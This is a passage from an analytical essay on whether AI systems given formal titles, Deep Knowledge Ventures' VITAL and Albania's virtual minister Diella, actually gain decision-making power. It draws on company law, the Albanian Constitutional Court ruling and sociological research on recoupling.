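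Each of these steps is plausible by itself, which can make the whole sequence look more likely than it is. If, for illustration, each of the five had a 70% chance of happening once the previous one had happened, the chance of reaching a new rule would be about 17%. Delegation by habit needs only the first four steps, so its chance would be about 24%. Real delegation could also happen without a title, so a low chance of delegation by this route would not mean that humans will keep control.

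### When a ceremony became practice

A structure adopted for show can come to govern daily work. Sociologists call this process recoupling, and two case studies from 2010 describe it in detail, though neither is about AI.

Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* draws on two years of observation in an urban elementary school in the United States. Schools can profess accountability, the idea that schools and teachers should answer for their results, and still leave teachers largely alone in their classrooms. This school did so until a new principal arrived who took accountability seriously and began to check what teachers were doing. Classroom work became closely tied to official policy, and teachers called the result "turmoil".

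In András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality*, a government agency in a post-communist country adopted a new budgeting policy on paper while its managers went on much as before. To keep up the appearance, the agency had to hire people who understood the new methods. Unlike many of the older managers, these newcomers believed in the policy, and as they gained influence, the agency began to carry it out.

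The agency is the closer parallel to Diella, because a budgeting policy, like a scoring system, limits officials' discretion. A virtual minister also needs engineers, data staff and someone to write its instructions. Some of them will want it to do the job the prime minister announced, and their careers may depend on whether it does. A prime minister who only wanted publicity could therefore create a small group of people with a reason to push for the virtual minister to do that job.

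In both cases, people with influence over the work wanted the policy put into practice. The principal could enter classrooms and make demands of teachers, and the agency's newcomers gained enough standing to change how it budgeted. Without such people, an appointment would probably remain ceremonial. VITAL's supplier had an interest in the program being used, but an outside supplier can't order a fund's partners to follow it.

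The comparison is weaker in other ways. Accountability had strong support from outside the school, while few people outside Albania's government were demanding a virtual minister. A principal can start enforcing a rule at once, whereas a procurement system has to work before anyone can rely on it. Both studies chose organisations in which recoupling occurred, so they show that it can happen but not how often. Westphal and Zajac found many incentive plans that went unused, which shows that recoupling does not always follow.

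Outside pressure can also close the gap between policy and practice. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on decoupling, argues that growing demands for accountability and transparency have pushed organisations to do this. But a government under pressure to explain what its virtual minister does could either give it real work or quietly drop the title. Staff might also follow the policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. For example, every tender could pass through Diella, but favoured firms could keep winning because someone had written the specifications to suit them.

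Cleckner and Hallett (2022) write in *Inhabited Institutionalism* that recoupling can unsettle an organisation and threaten its legitimacy if members find the new practices ineffective or insincere. In their example, when a company starts to take its diversity policy seriously, members of the dominant group may think the policy unfair, and the people it was meant to help may find it inadequate.

If Diella gained real power, officials who had lost their discretion and firms that used to win contracts would probably make similar complaints. The uproar in parliament, however, was about the title and came from politicians outside the procurement offices. If an appointment draws complaints from the opposition but not from staff, it is probably not changing anyone's work.

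### Delegation without a title

The most serious problem with this view is that people routinely hand decisions to software without giving it a title. Kulveit and colleagues mention that algorithms already make some of the choices in product recommendations, trading and logistics. In each of these areas, people bought the software because it was cheaper or faster, and it became hard to do without even though it had no seat on a board.

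Albania, like any country that wants to join the EU, must write a huge body of European legislation into its national law. In 2023 AKSHI opened a €2.6 million tender for using AI in this work, as EUISS recounts. Rama personally approached Mira Murati, the Albanian-born executive then at OpenAI, and they agreed to use ChatGPT to translate thousands of pages of legislation and speed up its adoption. A mistake in that work could end up in a law that binds every business in the country. Yet ChatGPT received no office, so nobody had to ask whether it met the constitutional requirements for a minister.

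A title may even slow delegation by attracting scrutiny. Diella's title drew foreign reporters to Tirana's procurement system and led the opposition to go to court. The opposition lost, but the court laid down a principle about public powers that is broad enough to cover software with no title. The appointment thus produced a legal obstacle to the delegation its critics feared, which might never have existed if AKSHI had simply installed a scoring tool in the procurement offices.

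However, scrutiny of the title does not always extend to the software. The Albanian government, for example, said nothing about Diella's data or supervisors. Arguments about an avatar can also draw attention away from the tools that officials use every day. So it is hard to say whether the title improved supervision of Albania's use of AI overall.

The objection defeats any claim that delegation needs a title, but it is less damaging to the weaker claim that a title can speed up delegation by changing what officials expect or by making it awkward to overrule the system. A study could test the weaker claim by comparing two procurement offices that used the same software but only one of which called it a minister. If officials in both offices accepted its rankings equally often, the title would have had no effect on delegation.

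### Signs that a title is gaining power

If titles lead to delegation, the powers of appointed systems should grow. A system that began by answering questions might go on to check documents, then rank bids, then choose winners unless an official objected. Growth alone would not be enough to show that titles were the cause, because software without a title is also taking on more work as it improves. The evidence would be stronger if appointed systems gained authority faster than similar tools without titles.

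This view also predicts that other organisations will imitate the early appointments. The publicity view predicts the same, since a stunt that wins headlines is worth copying. Imitation is therefore evidence of real delegation only if the later seats carry more power than the earlier ones. The United Arab Emirates' appointment of an AI system to its cabinet, for instance, supports this view only if the system can do more there than VITAL or Diella could.

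Changes in the law would be the clearest sign that titles are leading to real delegation. A legislature might allow a program to serve as a director, or let a contract take effect without an official's signature. Smaller rules could matter nearly as much but would get far less attention. For example, a procurement office might require written reasons only from people who depart from the system's ranking.

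## Whether the law allows an AI system to hold the office

Delaware, Britain and Hong Kong all bar programs from becoming company directors, although their legislators were not thinking about software. Legislators in Britain and Hong Kong were mainly worried that when one company sits on another's board, there may be no human to answer for a bad decision. The rules restrict who may be a director more tightly than they restrict how closely human directors may follow a program's advice.

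### Who may be a director

Delaware has the simplest rule. Section 141(b) of its corporation law allows only natural persons to be directors, which excludes both programs and other companies. Under the same subsection, the board acts by a majority vote of the directors present, if there is a quorum and the company's own rules don't require a larger majority. A program's vote therefore has no legal effect. Suppose a board of five humans and one program votes on an investment, with the humans three to two in favour and the program against. The proposal passes, but if the program's vote counted, the result would be a tie and the proposal would fail.

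Britain is more permissive. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires only that at least one director be a natural person, so a company with one human director can fill its other seats with companies. Parliament passed a ban on most corporate directors in 2015, but ten years later no government had brought it into force. A company can be a director because the law treats it as a person, able to own property, sign contracts and go to court. No British statute gives a program that status, so these rules don't directly allow an AI system to be a director.

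Hong Kong's present Companies Ordinance came into force on 3 March 2014, ten weeks before Deep Knowledge Ventures announced VITAL's appointment. It bars public companies, and private companies in the same group as a listed company, from having corporate directors. Other private companies may have them if at least one director is human. VITAL could not have become a director of a Hong Kong company in May 2014, as it was neither a human nor a company. Other countries may have different rules, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has since announced an AI board member with a vote.

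People who wanted a program on the board of a British or Hong Kong company could try setting up a second company, appointing it as a director of the first, and having whoever runs it vote as the program recommends. But if the second company were British, it would need a human director of its own, who could refuse to follow the program's recommendations.

The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed a more radical version that uses a limited liability company, a form of business whose owners can write most of its internal rules. The founder would sign an agreement binding the company to do whatever a program decides, and would then withdraw, leaving the company with no owners. Other lawyers doubt that a court would accept this. Deep Knowledge Ventures did not announce such an arrangement.

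### Why an observer's seat avoids the problem

The rules on who may be a director don't apply to observers, and a board can generally admit anyone it likes to its meetings. If VITAL had only observer status, as Möslein reports, it didn't have to be eligible to be a director.

Unlike a human observer, a program can't make an enforceable promise of confidentiality. The company therefore needs one from the supplier, whose engineers may be able to read whatever the program reads. The company should also be careful about letting the program read its lawyers' advice, because under American law, showing that advice to an outsider can let the company's opponents in a lawsuit obtain it.

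British law could also treat the supplier as a shadow director if the board regularly did as the program recommended, particularly if the supplier adjusted the program's settings to get the decisions it wanted. The program can't be a shadow director, since the definition covers only persons.

### How far directors may rely on a program

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, a director is "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts if the director reasonably believes that the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. A director who relies on a sound-looking valuation that turns out to be wrong will therefore usually escape liability.

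A program may not fit this list, because it is neither an officer nor an employee, and the outside expert has to be a "person". This may matter little in practice. If the finance director runs the program and presents the results, the board is relying on an officer's report, and if a software firm presents them, the board is relying on the firm. The harder case is a program that gave its results directly to the board, as an appointed member presumably would. Giving the program a seat could therefore leave the directors with less protection than keeping it in the finance department.

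In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute about the Disney board's reliance on a pay consultant, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways in which shareholders could overcome this protection. They could show that the directors didn't actually rely on the expert, didn't rely in good faith, or were at fault for choosing the expert carelessly. They could also show that the subject was outside the expert's field, or that the board overlooked something so obvious that the oversight was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. A board that used VITAL's first version, built for regenerative medicine, to judge a shipping company would have had trouble arguing that the question was within VITAL's competence.

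Directors who rely on advice still make the decision themselves, but Delaware's courts also allow them to delegate a good deal. In *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985), two merging oil companies had left a disputed estimate of their reserves to an outside engineering firm. The state's supreme court accepted this and called "an informed decision to delegate a task" an exercise of business judgment like any other. But the courts have also refused to enforce agreements that largely remove the directors' duty to use their own judgment in managing the company. A board can probably let a program estimate what a biotechnology firm is worth, but its legal position would be much weaker if it resolved to buy whatever the program picks.

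Britain's best-known case on supervision is *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999). Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after one of its traders, Nick Leeson, ran up huge hidden losses in Singapore. The government asked a court to ban some of Leeson's superiors from serving as directors. The judge did so, and explained that directors may delegate work and, within reason, trust the people who do it, but must keep supervising them and understand the business well enough to notice when something is wrong.

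In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who knows little about the projects acts sensibly in approving whatever her subordinate proposes. Under this duty, a court may agree that she had no better choice at the time and still ask why she had not kept herself informed. The law therefore discourages habitual delegation, but only somewhat, because the question usually comes up after a loss large enough for somebody to sue.

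### A veto without a seat

According to Finkel, the directors of Deep Knowledge Ventures agreed not to invest without VITAL's approval. Company law is more open to such an arrangement than to an AI director. British directors must exercise independent judgment, but under section 173 of the Companies Act they don't breach this duty by following an agreement that the company has properly entered into and that restricts their future choices. A contract between the company and one of its investors might qualify, but an informal understanding among the directors wouldn't.

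Delaware moved in the same direction in 2024, when the legislature added section 122(18) to the corporation law. The section allows a company to promise a stockholder by contract that it will not take specified actions. An investor could presumably make it a condition of funding that the company not buy any firm that a named program has scored below 60 out of 100. A low score would then block the purchase unless the investor agreed to waive the condition. The directors would still have to be loyal and careful when they approved the contract.

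A clause like this would give a program much more power than VITAL's announced vote, which would have had no effect under Delaware law. It would also attract little attention, since it could appear deep in a long investment agreement. The rule that directors must be human therefore governs who can hold the title, but a company that complies with it may still have bound itself to follow a machine.

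### Whether company law should change

Legal scholars disagree about whether boards should remain human. Möslein thinks directors can delegate work to software if they choose it carefully and keep overseeing it, but that they must make the central decisions themselves. He also points out that company law deeply assumes human directors. The duty of loyalty, for example, guards against a director who steers a contract to a relative, and liability works because people are afraid of losing their savings. If a legislature only deleted the word "natural" from Delaware's rule that directors must be natural persons, both safeguards would remain in law, but an AI director would have no relatives to favor or savings to lose.

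In *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019), Martin Petrin predicts that software will first support human managers and eventually replace them, including those on the board. Companies have boards of several people partly because no one person has enough time or knowledge, and because colleagues can check each other. Petrin thinks a capable enough system could do the work of both the board and the executives, so the law would no longer need to separate the two roles.

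John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller take a middle position in *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020). They think software could replace human directors first in what they call "self-driving subsidiaries", companies that a parent company sets up for a narrow job, such as owning a single building and collecting the rent. The directors of such a company have few decisions to make, and the parent can watch the results. If software came to run larger companies, Armour and Eidenmüller argue, the law would have to focus much more on the goals people had given it. Shame, if nothing else, will usually keep a human board told to maximise profit from causing some profitable harms.

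In *Artificially Intelligent Boards and the Future of Delaware Corporate Law*, Christopher Bruner argues that people who expect AI directors overestimate the technology and overlook how Delaware's courts work. Judges there decide whether a director has been loyal by looking closely at motives and circumstances, which makes little sense for a program. His doubts about the technology predate current AI systems and look weaker now, but his argument about the courts doesn't depend on them. Bruner also thinks the law might one day require boards to use AI. Directors already have a duty to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for detecting wrongdoing in the company. If AI became by far the cheapest way to do that well, a board that refused to use it might breach that duty.

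In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche accuse enthusiasts of comparing real, fallible directors with an imaginary, perfect machine. Many of the worst failures of company boards come from conflicts of interest, and someone with a conflict of interest may also choose the software, buy the data and set the goal. For example, a chief executive who has filled the board with friends can also choose a program that favours the chief executive's interests.

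Their argument is the most useful of these for judging the appointments made so far. Petrin, like Armour and Eidenmüller, mostly discusses machines that would one day manage better than people do. Even if such machines exist, the people in charge of a company will have to acquire one from somebody and configure it. The same objection applies to Rama's claim that a minister with no cousins can't be corrupt, since the people who maintain Diella have relatives they could favor.

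### The two Albanian decrees

Albania's constitution requires a minister to be a citizen over 18 and mentally competent, according to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's note published on the day of Rama's announcement. A program is not a citizen, and the firm wrote that the appointment was "viewed as symbolic" for that reason.

McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) reports that the government named Diella "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", but neither presidential decree appointed Diella in the way that it appointed a human. Decree 331 of 12 September 2025 appointed Rama prime minister, and its article 2 gave him responsibility for the virtual minister. Decree 333 of 15 September appointed the rest of the cabinet, and one sentence in its first article also covered this responsibility.

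The 39 opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to annul article 2 of the first decree and that one sentence of the second. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or any law. They said this intruded on the powers of other state bodies and bypassed the constitutional safeguards for appointing a minister.

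The judges considered the case on 26 May 2026 from written documents alone. They rejected the request by a majority on 8 October and published their full reasons on 9 November, nearly fourteen months after the first decree. They noted that no earlier ruling had dealt with artificial intelligence.

### Why the court did not review the decrees

Albania's Constitutional Court may hear only the kinds of case listed in Article 131 of the constitution. The judges considered three of them, under letters c, ç and e, and decided that the deputies' case fitted none of these.

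Letter c covers the constitutionality of normative acts, which lay down general rules, such as a regulation that every procurement office has to follow. An individual act, such as a letter of appointment, is addressed to a particular person. The judges found that the disputed provisions could have a legal effect on Rama personally but created no new powers or structures by themselves. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) put this in its headline as "no new ministry". Because the provisions contained no general rule, the court could not review them under letter c.

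The judges' reasoning is a little circular from the deputies' point of view. The deputies complained that the decrees had unlawfully created a ministry, and the judges replied that the decrees had created no ministry, so there was nothing to examine. But the reply also answers the complaint, because if the provisions create no powers, the government can't later cite them as the source of any.

Letter ç covers disputes between state bodies over which of them holds a power. The judges took a fairly broad view of what counts as a dispute. One can exist even if the bodies concerned deny it, because it depends on the kind of power at stake and whether one body's act affects another's. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the deputies failed because they lacked the standing to bring such a dispute. A group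 of deputies is not itself one of the bodies in conflict, and the judges found that the decrees had not directly harmed this group.

The bodies with the best claim to standing had little reason to challenge the decrees. If the decrees took a power from parliament, parliament would be the natural complainant, but Rama's party had a majority there and was unlikely to support a case against him. The president had signed the decrees, and the cabinet worked for Rama as prime minister.

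Letter e lets the court check whether a constitutional official was eligible for the post, holds another post that the constitution forbids, or took office by a proper procedure. It covers ministers, and it was the ground closest to the question most people had asked, whether a program can be a minister. The judges held that there was no actual constitutional official to check, whatever words the decrees used.

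Akin had treated the constitution's requirements as a test that was hard to apply to Diella. The court declined to apply that test, which might have required it to declare the appointment unlawful. Its decision left two decrees valid with the words "virtual minister" still in them.

Two of the judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to Zëri, they would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional. They must therefore have believed that the court could review the provisions on at least one ground. Even if they had prevailed, AKSHI could presumably have kept running the software without the title, since it predated both decrees.

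### What the ruling allows

The court did not review the decrees because it held that the office did not exist in law. A government could therefore make an AI program's grand title hard for the opposition to challenge in court by giving the program no powers and assigning it to a human minister.

The ruling gives less support to a government that wants the program to make decisions. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (Aleksi, 2026), a report for Albania's public broadcaster, the court reasoned that the prime minister has the power to create the platform, but that the platform has no legal personality and exercises no public functions. Choosing the winner of a public tender is a public function, so if Diella did this on its own, its role would contradict the court's description of it.

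The judges' statement that a technological tool cannot transfer or replace public powers supports the same conclusion. They derived it from the rule of law and the principle of legality, under which officials may use only the powers the law gives them.

This is a general principle, though, and the court did not use it to annul anything. It will probably be most useful in a later case. If the government ordered every procurement office to award contracts to the bidder that Diella ranked first, that order would be a general rule, so the court could review it under letter c and apply the principle it has already stated. The opposition could probably bring the case, because one-fifth of the deputies, or 28 of 140, can request such a review.

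The ruling fits well with the publicity view, which predicted that the legal documents would grant less than Rama announced. He had said that ministers had lost control of bids, but in law this became a task for him. The ruling is not good evidence about what Diella has done in practice, because the judges worked from documents about two decrees and did not need to find out whether officials were following its output.

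### The official who follows the output

The court decided who holds the power to award a contract, but not how that person must use it. According to McCarthy Tétrault, a human procurement expert is meant to review each of Diella's recommendations before it becomes official. If an expert received 200 recommendations in a year and approved them all without reading any, she would still legally hold the power. The judges' principle could support arguments both that she had unlawfully transferred it and that she had not.

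The government could argue that no transfer took place. A tool can't acquire public power, so the expert kept that power, exercised it by signing, and is responsible if the choice was bad. A losing bidder could argue that the law gave the decision to a human so that a human would think about it. On that view, signing without reading is in effect a transfer, and the award should be void. The bidder's interpretation does more to protect people from careless officials, while the government's makes contracts more secure.

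An English court faced a similar problem in 1970, in *Lavender v Minister of Housing*. A company wanted permission to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but followed a policy of refusing such requests whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, even though the housing minister had signed it. An Albanian judge would not have to follow this case, but could use the same reasoning if an official had adopted a policy of never departing from Diella's ranking.

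The European Union's highest court came closer to the subject in a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding on loans. EU law restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court was looking at real authority. The ruling protects individuals and not companies, so it would do little for most bidders even inside the EU. Albania is not a member, though it is adapting its laws to the EU's.

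A bidder would also have to prove that the expert hadn't read the file. McCarthy Tétrault mentions that the designers planned an audit trail, which would let investigators trace how a decision was made. It would help most if it recorded the expert's actions as well as the software's. A log showing only that she had clicked "approve" would add nothing to what the court already knew, but a record that she had opened a 300-page bid for eleven seconds before approving the ranking would be fairly persuasive evidence.

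Albania had few rules that could fill this gap when the appointment was made. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two Albanian civil-society organisations, reviewed the existing instruments and found that they contained technical guidance but no clear legal duties, and did not provide for oversight, responsibility or an assessment of the effects on human rights. The state's methodology for using AI was not binding, which the groups warned could create legal uncertainty about high-risk systems.

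The government began work on a general AI law in 2026. AKSHI (2026) put a draft out for public consultation from 29 May to 26 June, starting three days after the Constitutional Court considered the decrees. The draft covers the development, sale and use of AI systems, and its definition includes programs that produce recommendations as well as decisions. Including recommendations is useful because Diella's defenders can always describe its output that way.

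AKSHI, which built Diella, ran the consultation and held both public meetings at its own offices, so it helped write rules that would apply to its own system. For the expert with 200 recommendations, the most important rules would be modest ones. They would set how many files she may handle in a week, whether she has to give reasons when she agrees with the system as well as when she disagrees, and whether a losing bidder can see those reasons.

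## Whether VITAL decided anything at Deep Knowledge Ventures

Hong Kong law kept VITAL from becoming a director, but the partners of Deep Knowledge Ventures could still have agreed to follow its recommendations. Nobody outside the firm watched them decide. Most of the evidence about VITAL's role comes from Dmitry Kaminskiy, the senior partner and head of the board, who described that role differently in 2014 and 2017.

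### What the software did

VITAL stands for "Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences". According to Business Insider, it scanned a company's financing, clinical trials, intellectual property and previous funding rounds. It also sorted companies by their technology, the disease they hoped to treat and their place in the industry, so an investor could find a supplier of cell lines as well as a company developing a therapy. It then predicted whether a company would succeed, and this prediction served as a recommendation to invest or not.

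The first version of VITAL was simple. Aging Analytics (2014) wrote in its launch announcement that version 1.0 used "basic algorithms", and Charles Groome of Deep Knowledge Ventures told Business Insider that it was "not what you'd call AI at this stage". Both companies described it in their press releases as machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in many past examples. But Andrew Garazha, a senior analyst at Aging Analytics, said in the Deep Knowledge Ventures release that data on funding rounds, patents and trial results were often not public. The programmers had used fuzzy logic to work around this.

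Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true. A programmer might treat a company's patents as "strong" to degree 0.7 and its early results as "promising" to degree 0.4. A rule that requires both would typically take the lower figure, 0.4. If VITAL worked like this, its recommendations depended a good deal on the rules its programmers wrote.

Kaminskiy had ties to the people behind the program. Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014) reported that he had co-founded the Center for Biogerontology and Regenerative Medicine in Moscow, which helped to develop it. He also announced Aging Analytics' new chief executive at a forum that his fund sponsored, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *DKV Sponsors Forum on Commercialising Longevity Research*. Aging Analytics Agency later described itself as the fund's subsidiary. Kaminskiy praised VITAL in 2014 for its "unbiased, analytical,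 unemotional decisions", but an outside investor might have wanted to know more about who chose its rules.

### What the equal vote was supposed to mean

Business Insider reported that VITAL would vote on each investment like the other board members. Kaminskiy himself described a more modest role that week. He told Governance Intelligence that the board consisted of five anonymous partners, wealthy individuals from Hong Kong, Britain, China and Russia, who received VITAL's analysis before making a decision and could put questions to it. The partners might also have an idea of a type of company "that VITAL would then consider", so humans had at least some control over which companies it examined. ITBusiness.ca reported that, after the technology blog Betabeat covered the appointment, Kaminskiy made clear that no computer would be sitting at the boardroom table.

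None of these accounts explains how a prediction became a vote. If the program gave a company a 55% chance of success, that would count as a yes if the partners had set the threshold at 50%, but as a no if they had set it at 60%. Neither the firm nor its supplier announced a threshold, and no tally of votes is publicly known.

Dan Hon pointed out in Things That Caught My Attention that making investment decisions at a venture capital fund is different from sitting on its board. The partners could therefore count VITAL's output as a sixth vote without making it a director, and ignore that vote whenever they liked.

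### The investments

The firm linked VITAL to its investments in InSilico Medicine, a Baltimore company that uses computers to look for drugs against ageing, and Pathway Pharmaceuticals, a Hong Kong company that helps doctors choose cancer treatments. Both investments came before the appointment, so whatever VITAL contributed to them, it did not vote on them as a board member. FinSMEs' *InSilico Medicine Receives Seed Funding from Deep Knowledge Ventures* (2014) is dated 16 April, nearly three weeks before the fund licensed VITAL and four weeks before it announced the board seat. FinSMEs (2014) reported the Pathway investment on the same day.

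The partners may have used an early version before they had a licence, given Kaminskiy's connection to the developers, but accounts of its contribution differ. The fund said in its release that the tool had "informed" the two decisions, while Groome told Business Insider that it had helped to approve them. Aging Analytics credited its human experts with helping the fund close its first round of investing in both companies. InSilico had launched only on 6 March, less than six weeks before its funding was reported, so a program that studied clinical trials and previous funding rounds would have had very little data on it.

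The fund could easily have found these companies without software. In March 2014 the heads of both companies published a paper on screening drugs against ageing, and their co-authors included an Andrey Garazha, probably the analyst who spoke for VITAL two months later (Zhavoronkov, Buzdin and colleagues, *Signaling pathway cloud regulation for in silico screening and ranking*). Another paper, by Aliper, Belikov and colleagues, lists an Andrew Garazha at both InSilico and the Moscow centre. InSilico has since listed its shares in Hong Kong, so backing it early may have been an excellent decision, but people who already knew each other would probably have made it without VITAL.

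Investments made after May 2014 are a better test of VITAL's influence. In February 2015, Deep Knowledge Ventures agreed to invest more in InSilico through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. The partners had already backed the company once, so they had their own reasons to do so again. The fund's first aerospace investment, a stake in the Silicon Valley company Transplanetary announced in September 2014, is more revealing (Deep Knowledge Ventures, 2014). VITAL's first version covered only regenerative medicine. Kaminskiy had told Governance Intelligence that the software could in theory analyse anything, but the fund now planned to build a separate program, SPOCK, to recommend space investments. The partners had evidently bought the stake without waiting for a program designed to judge it.

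### The account Kaminskiy gave in 2017

"We treat it as a member of our board with observer status," Kaminskiy told Nikkei Asian Review in May 2017. He added that the board had agreed not to make "positive investment decisions without corroboration by Vital", which gave VITAL something close to a veto in place of its earlier equal vote. Appier, a Taiwanese technology company quoted in the Nikkei article, later reposted it as *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*.

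Kaminskiy did not give a date for this agreement. If it already existed in September 2014, the partners must have made an exception for Transplanetary, used VITAL well outside its field, or meant the agreement to cover only biotechnology. If they made it later, VITAL may have gained power after its appointment, as people who expect a title to lead to delegation would predict. It is unclear from the interview which happened. "Corroboration" is also vague, since it might mean a score above a fixed level or only that the partners saw nothing alarming in the output.

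Two other accounts probably aren't independent evidence. Möslein's statement that the directors treated VITAL as a member "with observer status" uses Kaminskiy's words. Finkel (2019), in *The innovation imperative*, called VITAL a "super-director" because of its veto, and said that it also voted. His other details, including the fifty parameters, the planned successor and the forecast of companies that run without humans, all appear in the 2017 interview. Finkel said he had checked what had become of VITAL, but he did not mention minutes of a meeting or a blocked investment. So the only evidence for the veto is probably what Kaminskiy told one newspaper.

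### How much a vote or a veto could change

If the partners kept to the agreement, VITAL's position in 2017 was stronger than the one they had announced in 2014, even though "observer" sounds like a demotion. To compare the two positions, suppose five humans each vote yes or no independently and at even odds, which gives 32 equally likely combinations of votes. If VITAL has an equal sixth vote, an investment needs four votes out of six. If VITAL has a veto, the investment needs a majority of the five humans and VITAL's support.

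| Humans in favour | Combinations | Does a sixth vote decide the result? | Does a veto decide the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 16 | No | No |
| 3 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 or 5 | 6 | No | Yes |

The sixth vote is decisive in 10 of the 32 cases (31%) and the veto in 16 (50%). An observer that can only speak is never formally decisive, however persuasive the others find it. With either a vote or a veto, VITAL can block some investments that most of the humans support, but it can't push through one that most of them oppose, because two human votes and VITAL's make only three. The veto can block an investment even when all the humans support it.

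Even odds of a yes vote are unrealistic, since partners tend to discuss companies before voting and drop the ones they dislike. If each of the five has an 80% chance of voting yes, the sixth vote decides the outcome in only about 20% of cases, while the veto can decide it in about 94%. As the humans agree more with one another, a single vote becomes less likely to decide the outcome and a veto becomes more likely to.

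These figures measure how often VITAL could change the result if the humans accepted its output. An informal veto may not hold when it becomes inconvenient, because the people who agreed to it can agree to drop it. They can also avoid a clash by never proposing a company that the program is likely to reject, or by changing its inputs. If the program's maintainers were close to Kaminskiy, a veto for VITAL might have given him more influence over the other partners, though there is no evidence that he used it that way.

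An AI with a working veto over investments would be unusual even now. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed people introducing AI tools at venture capital firms. The tools sped up the search for companies and the checks before an investment, but humans kept the final authority to invest.

### Whether VITAL saved the fund

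In the 2017 interview, Kaminskiy claimed that VITAL had saved the fund from collapse by keeping it out of "overhyped projects". If true, this would be strong evidence that VITAL had real authority, but he named none of the projects. Checking the claim would require a list of the companies the partners turned down, a record of what the partners thought of them before seeing VITAL's output, and the companies' later results. No such record from outside the firm has come to light.

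Even a list of rejected companies that later failed would be weak evidence of VITAL's skill. According to the interview, around 96% of drugs fail to get through clinical trials. Suppose the partners wanted to back ten drug projects, and a program blocked eight of them at random. Seven or eight of the blocked projects would probably have failed anyway. The program would have saved the fund a lot of money by making it invest less, without any skill. To show skill, VITAL would also have had to let the rare successes through.

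One part of Kaminskiy's story makes the veto more believable. The 2014 releases advertised a program that predicted success. By 2017 he was saying that the analysts had studied thousands of companies and found some good predictors of failure, but no reliable signs of success. A tool like that is more useful for stopping investments than for choosing them, so partners who trusted it might well have given it a veto.

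He also credited VITAL with changing the fund's whole strategy. He said its analysis showed that longevity companies had better chances than most of biotechnology, and that the fund then focused on them exclusively. But in May 2014 the fund already described itself as focused on age-related disease and regenerative medicine, and Kaminskiy had co-founded a centre for the study of ageing. The fund did have wider interests for a while, as the space investment shows, so it may have narrowed its focus later. VITAL could have encouraged that, but it probably wasn't what got Kaminskiy interested in longevity.

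### What became of the seat

The company that had licensed VITAL to the fund was dissolved on 4 April 2017, five weeks before the Nikkei interview, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for AGING ANALYTICS AGENCY LTD*. The software may have continued without it. The interview credited VITAL to a team of data specialists that the fund had acquired, which suggests that the work had moved in-house or that Kaminskiy no longer distinguished much between the two firms. A later company also used the Aging Analytics name, and Companies House's *Company Overview for AGING ANALYTICS LTD* lists a Dmitrii Caminschii, probably Kaminskiy under another spelling, as a director from February 2019.

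Kaminskiy had promised a second version, VITAL 2.0, for the second half of 2017. It was meant to read scientific papers, grants, patent applications and the biographies of a company's staff. According to Finkel, it had still not replaced the first version by March 2019. *At the crossroads of people and technology* (Landenberger, 2019) reported that in August 2019 the fund was still crediting VITAL with better decisions than its human colleagues. Four weeks later, Fortune reported that VITAL was no longer in use.

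The firm does not seem to have announced that VITAL was no longer on the board. If the partners had really needed its support to invest, they would have had to replace the program or end the agreement before investing again. No account has emerged of them doing either.

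## Who awards Albania's public contracts

Officials still award Albania's public contracts. No tender decided by Diella has come to light since Edi Rama gave it the job in September 2025. In November 2026 he said the government was ready to start building the procurement system in which Diella is meant to work. The outcome of Rama's promise is easier to trace than the decisions Deep Knowledge Ventures made in private, because governments leave behind speeches, laws and court files.

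### From assistant to minister

AKSHI launched Diella on the e-Albania portal in January 2025. Anliker, a journalist at a Swiss newspaper, writes that the first version answered citizens' questions and guided them through online services, and that a speaking avatar followed a few months later. Anti-Corruption Portal's *AI to Combat Corruption in Procurement in Albania* (2025) reports that AKSHI developed Diella in its AI incubator on Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service for running OpenAI's language models.

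A language model answers by predicting likely text from the user's question and whatever instructions and documents its developers supply, so a citizen can ask in ordinary words how to get a certificate instead of searching through menus. By September 2025, officials were crediting Diella with helping to issue about 36,600 digital documents and provide nearly 1,000 services, according to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*. That is useful clerical help, at roughly 4,500 documents a month, but it is poor evidence that Diella could handle tenders. Issuing a birth certificate means repeating facts already in a register, while judging a bid to build a road requires deciding whether the firm can do the work at that price.

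Albania planned to use AI in procurement before Diella received its title. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI at several steps, according to Brojka's *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (2026), a policy paper for the civil-society group European Movement Albania. In spring 2025, when Diella was still a virtual assistant, Rama announced that AI would power 95% of the procurement process. A system developed with Microsoft would remove human contact from nearly every stage, and he expected it to be "fully operational" by the end of 2026, Tirfax News reported.

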